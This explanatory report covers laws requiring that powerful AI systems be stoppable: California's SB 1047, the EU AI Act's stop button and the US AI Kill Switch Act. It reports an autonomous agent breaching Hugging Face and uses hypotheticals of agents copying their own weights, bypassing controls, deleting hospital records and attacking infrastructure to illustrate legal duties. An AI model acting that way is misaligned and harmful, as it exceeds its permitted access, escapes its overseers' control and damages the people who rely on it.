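# Laws that require AI systems to be shut down: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the federal AI Kill Switch Act

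## What a law can require when it requires an AI system to be stoppable

Since 2024, legislators in California, the European Union and the United States Congress have drafted rules to ensure that someone can stop a powerful AI system. Some require the company that runs the system to keep a means of stopping it, while others let a government order the company to shut it down. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a stop button in certain systems. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), they introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging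 Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Congress has not passed any of this. In early December 2026 lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a federal AI law should include, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), though some wanted a kill switch. President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord in September 2026, but it is voluntary and deals mostly with measures such as internal and external audits.

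### Training, inference and who holds the weights

Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text, images or other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Once training ends, the weights are a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model. Running it to produce outputs is called inference. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost.

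"Stopping" a system can mean different acts. A company can halt a training run, stop inference on every machine it operates, or cut off a single customer. It can also slow a system down without stopping it, and Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the federal bill as requiring the ability to throttle a system, suspend it or shut it down. None of these acts destroys the weights, so a company that keeps them can restart the model.

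A developer's ability to stop a model depends on how it distributes the model. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable general models, keep the weights private and sell hosted access. The customer's software sends a request over the internet to a model running on servers that the developer owns or rents, and receives the answer. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with the hardware can download and run these open-weight models.

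An insurance company might use a model to sort claims. If the developer hosts the model, the insurer sends every claim to the developer's servers. The developer can cut off the insurer by cancelling its access, or cut off every customer by stopping the servers. If the insurer has instead downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on a machine in its own building, the developer may not know that this copy exists. The developer can take down the download page, delete its own copy and withdraw the licence, but the insurer's copy will keep sorting claims, with or without an internet connection. Only the insurer, or someone with power over the insurer, can stop it.

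A government's ability to stop a model also depends on who holds its weights. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reported that Lieu and Moran, when announcing their bill, said the Department of Commerce had used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so a restriction on one company could affect users everywhere. Theft or publication of the weights would remove that advantage. SB 1047 reflected this limit by defining a full shutdown to cover only the copies and derivatives that the developer controls.

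Using a central switch can do damage even when the switch works, because a hospital or electricity network that depends on a hosted model loses it at the same moment as everyone else. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and the federal bill includes a similar requirement for the officials who would write the rules.

### Three legal devices

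The most basic requirement is to keep a shutdown capability, meaning the technical and organisational means of stopping a system. SB 1047 required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. The federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would direct the Department of Homeland Security to impose a comparable duty by rule. The EU AI Act instead gives the ability to stop a high-risk system to the organisation that uses it in its work, called the deployer. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of regulated products. Under *Article 14*, the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The procedure has to work on the deployer's own system but need not stop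 the same product elsewhere.

A capability duty requires a company to be able to shut down its AI system, but does not specify when anyone has to do so. A company that kept a working switch but chose not to use it while its model did serious damage would not breach that particular duty.

A legislature can narrow this gap by requiring developers to state in advance when they will shut a model down. SB 1047 required each developer to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and make sure that its staff implemented the protocol as written. Suppose a developer had written that it would shut a model down if the model copied its own weights to an outside server. If the model had then done so and the developer had kept it running, the state's Attorney General could have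 compared the developer's conduct with its protocol. But the developer chooses the conditions, and a vague condition commits it to very little. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring protocols specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them.

The third device is a government power to issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction to limit, suspend or stop a system. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue one after determining that a covered incident, as defined in the bill, had occurred. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." The commerce secretary could therefore intervene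 before any harm, on a prediction that might be wrong, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would require an incident to have occurred first.

A company also cannot obey a government order to shut down every running copy of its model within the hour unless it has already built a way to find and stop them.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

Much of AI safety law deals with testing, audits and reporting rather than switches or orders. Testing rules require a developer to look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. Audit rules require an outsider to check whether the developer met its obligations, and reporting rules require the developer to notify an authority when something goes wrong. SB 1047 included a testing procedure, an independent audit every year from 2026, and reports of safety incidents to the Attorney General. Such rules matter for shutdown because a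 company or an official has to know that a system is misbehaving before deciding to stop it.

Liability comes afterwards and determines who pays. Three terms recur in the debate:

- Negligence makes a person or company pay for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care.
- Strict liability makes it pay for harm that it caused, however careful it was.
- A civil penalty is a sum that it pays to the government for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction and often without proof that anyone came to harm.

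Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, deletes a hospital's records. To win a negligence case, the hospital would have to show that a careful developer would have acted differently, perhaps by testing the agent more thoroughly or cutting off its access sooner. Under strict liability, it would have to show only that the agent caused the loss. A civil penalty could apply even if the records were intact, for instance if an inspector found that the developer had no way to stop the agent. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on civil penalties, calculated per day.

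### Why the laws use thresholds

A shutdown duty for every AI product would cover spam filters and student projects, so legislators want to single out the few models that might cause a catastrophe. There is no agreed way to test whether a model will be dangerous before it is trained. Computing power is a convenient substitute because a developer has to plan and pay for it before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

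The threshold for coverage is usually the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) if the computing power also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act instead combines thresholds of $100 million in computing cost and $500 million in yearly revenue.

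A rough conversion of operations into dollars can start with a hypothetical chip that performs up to 10^15 operations per second, about the level of Nvidia's H100. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The assumed rental price is $2 an hour, a round figure for illustration.

- 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 per second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
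- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

With 25,000 chips, the run would take about 116 days. On these assumptions, the model meets both of SB 1047's tests. The same model would fall outside the bill if the rental price fell below about $1.44 an hour. At $1 an hour, for example, the run would cost about $69 million.

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set only in dollars likewise lets a developer train a more powerful model without reaching it. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations on this chip, and at $1 it buys twice as many. Better training methods also weaken a threshold set in operations, because they get more capability out of the same number of operations. Both bills therefore provided for revision. A California agency would have reset SB 1047's operation count from 2027, and the Secretary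 of Homeland Security would update the federal definitions every year.

A revenue threshold is based on a company's sales rather than what its model can do. It spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has built a very capable model and hardly begun to sell it.

### A kill function already in law

Financial regulators in the EU have already addressed a smaller version of this problem. Since January 2018, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms to have a "kill functionality" if they trade using software that can place orders without a person approving each one. In an emergency, a firm must be able to withdraw any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, from any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.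 *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), the text as the European Commission adopted it, explains that a withdrawal cannot be effective without that knowledge. The firm's compliance staff must have access to the function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, lets a firm meet the rule with a mixture of procedures and switches across separate systems, as long as a single decision by the firm can withdraw every order at once. Trading venues must also have a kill function. Under a companion regulation, which Britain's financial regulator reproduces (FCA, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*), a venue must be able to cancel a member's orders after the authorities suspend that member, so the authorities can have the orders removed even if the firm does nothing. Supervisors still apply these rules, and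 in February ESMA (2026) published a briefing on how national authorities should oversee algorithmic trading.

Trading is easier to stop, however, because an unexecuted order is on a known exchange under a known firm's name, whereas copies of an open-weight model can be anywhere. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, just as stopping an AI agent does not restore files it has already deleted.

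### The instruments and their status

The two federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The position on 4 December 2026 was as follows:

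- SB 1047 (California): the legislature passed it on 28 and 29 August 2024, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so it never became law.
- EU AI Act: in force since 1 August 2024, though amendments of July 2026 postponed its high-risk duties, including the stop button, to December 2027 and August 2028.
- SB 53 (California): a state law on frontier models, in effect since 1 January 2026.
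- RAISE Act (New York): a state law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's frontier safety law: Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, listed it beside the California and New York laws in September 2026.
- FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee; one of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it.
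- AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917): introduced on 23 July 2026, and still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November.
- Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (EU): binding on algorithmic traders since 3 January 2018.

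## The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators rewrote its shutdown clause several times before passing the bill in August. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down, and operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer. It did not let any state agency order a shutdown.

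### Who had to comply

The thresholds given earlier, more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, applied to models trained from scratch. Developers were to estimate the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training, so a later fall in prices would not have exempted a model from the bill.

A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning an existing covered model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. On the previous section's hypothetical chip, at $2 an hour, that much fine-tuning takes about 20.8 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million, so the operations test was the harder one to meet. If a company met both tests, the result was a new covered model, and the shutdown duty applied to it. A company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations, according to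 the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's supporters wrote.

In June 2024, no existing model met these thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed.

The bill also covered "derivatives" of a covered model. These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning, for instance by giving the model new tools. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the ordinary case, in which a developer spends a few hundred thousand dollars adapting its own model for customers. The exclusion was probably a drafting error, because the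 June draft had no cost condition and the supporters' summary treated any modified version as a derivative. The bill required courts to construe it liberally, so a judge might well have included the cheaper versions anyway.

### What a full shutdown would have stopped

Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
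- a covered model that the developer controls;
- all covered model derivatives that the developer controls.

To meet this definition, a developer would have had to stop its own researchers from using the model as well as close its public service, and switch off customised versions as well as the main one. The shutdown provisions set no conditions for restarting the model afterwards. A separate section would have banned the use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage caused in specified ways, or comparably grave harm.

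The bill did not define "controlled". A copy on the developer's own servers would clearly have counted, and a copy on servers the developer rented almost certainly would have too. The copy that the insurer downloaded in the previous section would not have counted, and neither would a stolen copy. The bill addressed the risk of theft through a separate duty to put cybersecurity protections in place before training.

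It is harder to say whether a developer controlled a copy it had licensed to someone else. A developer might license its weights to a cloud company that runs the model in its own data centres and sells access to it. If the contract let the developer require the company to shut the model down, a court could reasonably have found that the developer controlled that copy. Without such a term, the argument for control would have been much weaker.

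### What the developer had to do

The developer had to put the shutdown capability in place before beginning the initial training of a covered model. A model can cause harm during training or internal testing, and a rule that applied only from release would not have covered that period.

The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down "promptly" but set no time limit. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it also left the method to the developer. A developer might have cut the power, stopped the software that runs the model or revoked the model's access to its servers. Any method would have required an up-to-date list of every running copy and someone with the authority to stop them all. California's Government Operations Agency was to issue guidance on the bill's duties by January 2027 and could have suggested a time limit. Developers would have had to consider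 the guidance but would not have been required to follow it.

SB 1047 required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a model, and section 22603(a)(3)(H) required the protocol to state the conditions for a full shutdown. The developer would therefore have written these conditions before it could test the model. It could have revised or even loosened them later, but the protocol had to include a procedure for changes, and the developer had to review it every year and publish an updated copy within 30 days of any material change.

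Even then, the public might not have seen the conditions, because the developer could redact the published protocol where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

The bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. For example, if an electricity company used a hosted model to balance supply and demand, the developer might have warned the company and given it an hour to switch to another system. The bill did not specify how much weight to give the risk or how long a delay it could justify. Leaving the electricity company's copy running would have made the shutdown only partial, which the bill did not forbid.

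The bill also exempted products and services from the developer's duties to the extent that those duties strictly conflicted with the terms of a contract with a federal body. A military contract that required uninterrupted service might have created such a conflict. The bill would still have covered the same model's other uses.

### The duty on computing clusters

Many developers train and run their models on rented machines, so the bill placed a second shutdown duty on the operators of those machines. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, are connected by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.

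The hypothetical chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would need 100,000 of them to qualify. The 25,000 chips in the earlier calculation would have been too few, even though they could have trained a covered model in about 116 days. However, chips perform more operations per second at lower numerical precision, and the bill did not specify a level of precision, so the number of chips required might have been lower.

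The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator needed written procedures for identifying the customer and its business purpose, and for assessing whether the customer intended to train such a model. Section 22604(a)(6) also required the operator to be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or run models under the customer's control.

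This clause referred to "models", not only to covered models under a developer's control, so it could have applied to some open-weight copies that their developer could not stop. If a company had downloaded an open-weight model and run thousands of copies on a very large rented cluster, the cluster's operator would have needed the means to shut them down. If the company had instead run one copy in its own building, neither the developer nor any cluster operator would have had a duty that covered it.

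The bill did not specify when a cluster operator had to use this power. It required developers, but not operators, to write down their shutdown conditions. If a developer had refused to stop a dangerous model, the operator could have stopped it but would have had no duty to.

### How the clause changed

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), already defined a full shutdown. It required a developer to keep the ability to shut a model down only until the developer made a "positive safety determination". This was a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, the bill's term for an ability to enable disasters such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon. In April the Legislature renamed this exception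 the "limited duty exemption" but did not change the definition of a full shutdown.

| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | When the developer's duty ended | What cluster operators had to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | All copies and derivatives on machines in the custody, control or possession "of a person" | On a positive safety determination | Shut down in an emergency |
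| 16 April | Same as February | On a limited duty exemption | Same as February |
| 5 June | Copies and derivatives on machines of the original developer or a cluster operator, except under certain standard licences | On a limited duty exemption | Same as February |
| 18 June (committee's proposal) | Any of: training, the covered model, derivatives that the developer controls | No end date | Shut down resources that train or run such models |
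| August (final text) | All of: training, and the model and derivatives that the developer controls | No end date | Shut down resources that train or run the customer's models |

The exemption was removed after industry groups criticized it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer had to show that a model was safe before training it, but could not test the model without training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), answered that the bill only required a developer to determine whether it could find the model safe. A developer that could not do so could still train the model with the safeguards in place, and the committee expected most developers to be in that position.

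The Assembly committee agreed with the Chamber that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist. But its solution was to abolish the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have the shutdown duty. It reasoned that a bill based on the danger of very large models should not fully exempt some of them.

Removing the exemption also removed a direct requirement to stop operating a model. Under the spring versions, a developer that had claimed the exemption by mistake and in good faith could stay within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The final bill had no equivalent requirement.

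Legislators made further changes between June and August. The June proposal defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items, so a developer might have argued that being able to halt training was enough. The final text changed "any" to "all". It also added the words about critical infrastructure and limited both the covered model and its derivatives to those the developer controls. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that Anthropic was behind many of the last set of amendments, which the Appropriations Committee made.

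### The dispute over open-weight models

Critics of the early bill feared that developers could not publish the weights of a covered model and still comply with the shutdown duty. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its derivatives. It said developers lose that control once someone else downloads the model.

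The February wording gave some grounds for this fear. It covered machines in the custody, control or possession "of a person", without saying which person. If that meant the developer, the duty covered only the developer's own and rented machines, but if it meant anyone, the duty extended to the insurer's building. The narrow reading was more plausible, since the broad one would have required the impossible. But a developer's lawyer could hardly have ignored the Senate Judiciary Committee, which called the requirement a "kill switch" and described it as covering all copies on all computers and storage devices, without mentioning custody or control.

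Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener promised to change the bill to address open-source concerns, including the scope of the shutdown requirement. The 5 June version applied the requirement to the machines of the original developer or a cluster operator. It excluded any model obtained under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. A developer that offered its weights to everyone on the same standard terms would therefore not have had to stop the copies people made. If it had negotiated a licence with a selected partner, it might have had to stop that partner's copy.

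The Chamber of Commerce considered this exclusion insufficient and too hard to interpret. It also objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the licence test with one based on whether the developer controls the derivative. It explained that a developer could put the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model, so the model itself would not need one. The committee wrote that people who downloaded open models could "rest easy".

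This made it fairly clear that the shutdown duty did not extend to open-weight copies outside the developer's control, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms it. Critics still opposed the bill on behalf of open-weight models. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm a16z had published an open letter claiming that the bill would "stifle open-source AI". After the legislature passed the bill, an *Open Letter* asking the governor to veto it made much the same claim.

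The remaining objection was about liability for other people's misuse of a published model. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned in an August letter to Wiener that big companies would release fewer models if the law held them liable for such misuse. Smaller firms that could not afford to train their own models relied on those releases.

This objection had some basis in the bill's text. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, but the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm covered derivatives even if the developer did not control them. The developer also could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

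The Assembly committee had doubted whether developers could guarantee the safety of models that others had modified. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behaviour. On these figures, the original training used about 65 million times as much text. Yet under the June text, the original developer would have stayed responsible for versions fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill.

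The final bill required developers to take reasonable care and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so developers were not responsible for every misuse. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Because a developer cannot recall weights once others have them, this limit made the decision to release them more consequential, and a cautious company might have decided against it. The critics were right that this could reduce open releases, although they could not show by how much.

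### The nearest thing to a shutdown order

The final bill would have given two state bodies no power over individual models, so neither could have told a developer to stop training or running one. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds, made rules for audits and issued guidance. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved those regulations and guidance.

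The February version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to advise on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency, and on what the governor could order in response. The division's advice would have covered the governor's existing powers without adding new ones. The final text dropped both the division and this advisory role.

The remaining way to force a shutdown was through the courts. Under section 22606(a)(4), the Attorney General could sue over a violation of the bill and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The February bill had expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights. The final text mentioned neither, but it let the court grant any other relief it considered appropriate, so a judge could still have ordered a shutdown. It also made injunctions easier to seek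 by dropping the February bill's requirement of harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The Attorney General would still have needed to show a violation. If a hosted model had begun breaking into water companies' control systems, the state could have argued that the developer was using a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an order to stop using it would have amounted to a shutdown. If an AI agent had deleted one hospital's records, the damage might have been too small for that argument, and the state would have had to find another breach, such as a failure to follow the developer's own protocol. The ban on risky use also would not have applied to work that was exclusively training or evaluation. To halt a training run, the state would have needed to show a different violation, for example that the developer had never built the shutdown capability.

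Courts can act quickly in an emergency, but only after someone brings a case. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, so the Attorney General might not have heard about a dangerous model until the third day.

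## Safety testing, liability and the veto of SB 1047

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a dangerous model only after learning that it was dangerous. The bill left most of the work of finding that out to the developer. The California Legislature's final text would have required a developer to test its model, hire an outside auditor, sign a yearly statement of compliance and report incidents.

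### What counted as a critical harm

The testing and liability rules both depended on the term "critical harm". Section 22602(g) listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
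- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from readily available information or from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute.

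These conditions excluded many serious accidents besides the deletion of one hospital's records. A trading agent that lost $600 million through a simple error would probably not have counted, because such a mistake is not normally a crime.

### Testing before release

A developer had to describe its testing procedure in its safety and security protocol before training began, and assess the model itself before releasing it. The assessment also had to come before most internal use, such as having the model write the company's software. Only training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance were exempt. Sections 22603(b) and (c) required the developer to:

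1. assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
2. record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years;
3. take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
4. take reasonable care to make the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, traceable to it;
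5. hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Under SB 1047, a dangerous ability did not by itself rule out a model's release. If tests showed that a model could guide a chemist through making a nerve agent, the developer could have trained it to refuse such requests, added a filter on its own servers and concluded that the remaining risk was reasonable. But anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing. The bill required testing to account for such modifications, so a developer might have been allowed to sell access to a model hosted on its own servers but not to publish the weights.

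The bill did not name any tests, set a passing score or define "unreasonable" risk. Developers would have had to consider industry practice and guidance from bodies such as the federal AI Safety Institute, but they would not have needed an agency's approval to release a model. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) cited the bill's reliance on developers' self-assessment as evidence that it was "light-touch".

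Representative Lofgren considered the same flexibility a defect. In her August letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she argued that the bill based liability on guidance and standard evaluations that did not yet exist. She was right that a developer could not have known in advance which tests would satisfy a court. But the bill required only reasonable care, so a developer that tested thoroughly and still missed a danger would have had a defence.

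### Audits, statements and incident reports

SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have seen the unredacted documents and reported on any breaches and on whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. The developer would have had to publish the report, with redactions where necessary, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, so the first year's audits could have taken place without them.

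The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the Attorney General. The statement would have included an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, along with an explanation of how the signatory had checked compliance. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release or its first use for anything beyond the exempt purposes.

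The 72-hour reporting duty applied to events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet suffered any. The increase had to come about in one of four ways:

- a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request;
- theft, escape or other loss of control over the weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

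If an agent had copied its own weights to an outside server, for example, the developer would probably have had to report it, even if staff deleted the copy within an hour. The developer would have had to report the deletion of the hospital's records only if it pointed to a larger danger, perhaps because the agent had bypassed its controls.

The bill protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, which gave the state a source of information besides the developer's own reports. The protection also covered concerns about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill.

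### Who could sue, and for how much

Section 22606 would have let the Attorney General sue developers that broke the bill's rules. The hospital could not have sued under the bill, but it could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim because the bill left other laws in place. Employees could have asked a court to protect them from retaliation.

In many cases the dispute would have been over whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive:

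- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

Comparing a developer's safety protocol with those of its rivals would have put pressure on a company that did much less. The comparison would have been less useful if every large developer had a weak protocol, because a weak one would then have looked normal.

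The maximum civil penalty depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that cost $100 million, roughly the minimum for coverage, the calculation is:

- first violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million
- each later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

For the $139 million model in the report's earlier calculation, the penalty limits would have been $13.9 million and $41.7 million. The cost excluded salaries and data and was based on cloud prices at the time of training, so a later fall in prices would not have reduced the penalty.

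The Attorney General could have claimed these penalties only for violations from 2026 onwards that injured or killed someone, involved property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The damage did not have to amount to a critical harm. If a developer had ignored its own protocol and its agent had then deleted the hospital's records, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty. But if an auditor had found, before anything went wrong, that a developer could not shut down its model, the Attorney General could probably have obtained only a court order to fix the problem.

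Operators of computing clusters faced much smaller penalties, but they could be fined even if no harm occurred. An operator without the required shutdown capability risked a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A $50,000 fine would be negligible for a company that rents out 100,000 advanced chips.

The bill also allowed claims for damages, including punitive damages, which California courts award for malice, oppression or fraud. If a disaster caused $500 million of damage, a claim for the full loss would have been 50 times the first penalty on the $100 million model. An earlier version directed damages to "persons aggrieved", but the final text did not specify who would receive them.

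The bill would have voided any contract clause that let a developer escape this liability, such as terms of service requiring the hospital to cover sums the developer owed under the bill. Courts could also have held affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had structured themselves to avoid paying.

### What the August amendments changed

The August amendments reduced the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and the planned regulator and changed the legal standard for developers. Anthropic (2024), the company behind the Claude models, had asked for much of this in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, and had offered to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the California Legislature's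 version of 3 July and the final text.

| Subject | Version of 3 July | Request by Anthropic | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished; an existing agency took over its main tasks |
| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Remove perjury | Signed statement, no mention of perjury |
| Civil penalties | For any violation from 2026 | Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Only after harm or for an imminent threat |
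| Injunctions | Only after harm or for an imminent threat | Sharply limit enforcement before harm | No such condition |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Reasonable care, with four factors |
| First yearly audit | 2028 | No request | 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
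| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Required |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Remove | Removed |

Under the July version of the bill, the state could have fined a developer before any harm occurred. The amendments replaced that power with the power to seek an injunction. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he wrote that the Attorney General would still have had to meet a high standard, because California law already reserved injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

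Anthropic argued that safety practice was too new for the state to prescribe. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had revealed many ambiguities. It wanted developers to choose their own precautions and face liability if poor ones led to a catastrophe. It also objected to having to describe tests in full before a training run that might last months. The final bill accordingly required developers to record specific tests before release rather than before training.

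Anthropic may not have been responsible for every change it had requested. Calvin attributed the removal of the Frontier Model Division to stakeholders worried about institutional overhead, and the end of uniform pricing to complaints from startups and larger companies. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said that he had addressed industry leaders' core concerns and accommodated the open-source community, though he had not met every request.

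Some amendments made the bill stricter. Audits would have started two years earlier and followed binding rules, and developers would have had to publish their protocols. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It was still concerned that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to decide what "reasonable care" meant.

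### The main objections

Lofgren's objection to liability for other people's misuse still applied after the amendments, because the duty of reasonable care also covered copies outside the developer's control. Anthropic defended this kind of responsibility in its July letter. It argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from planning one on its machine. Anthropic said AI developers should therefore investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

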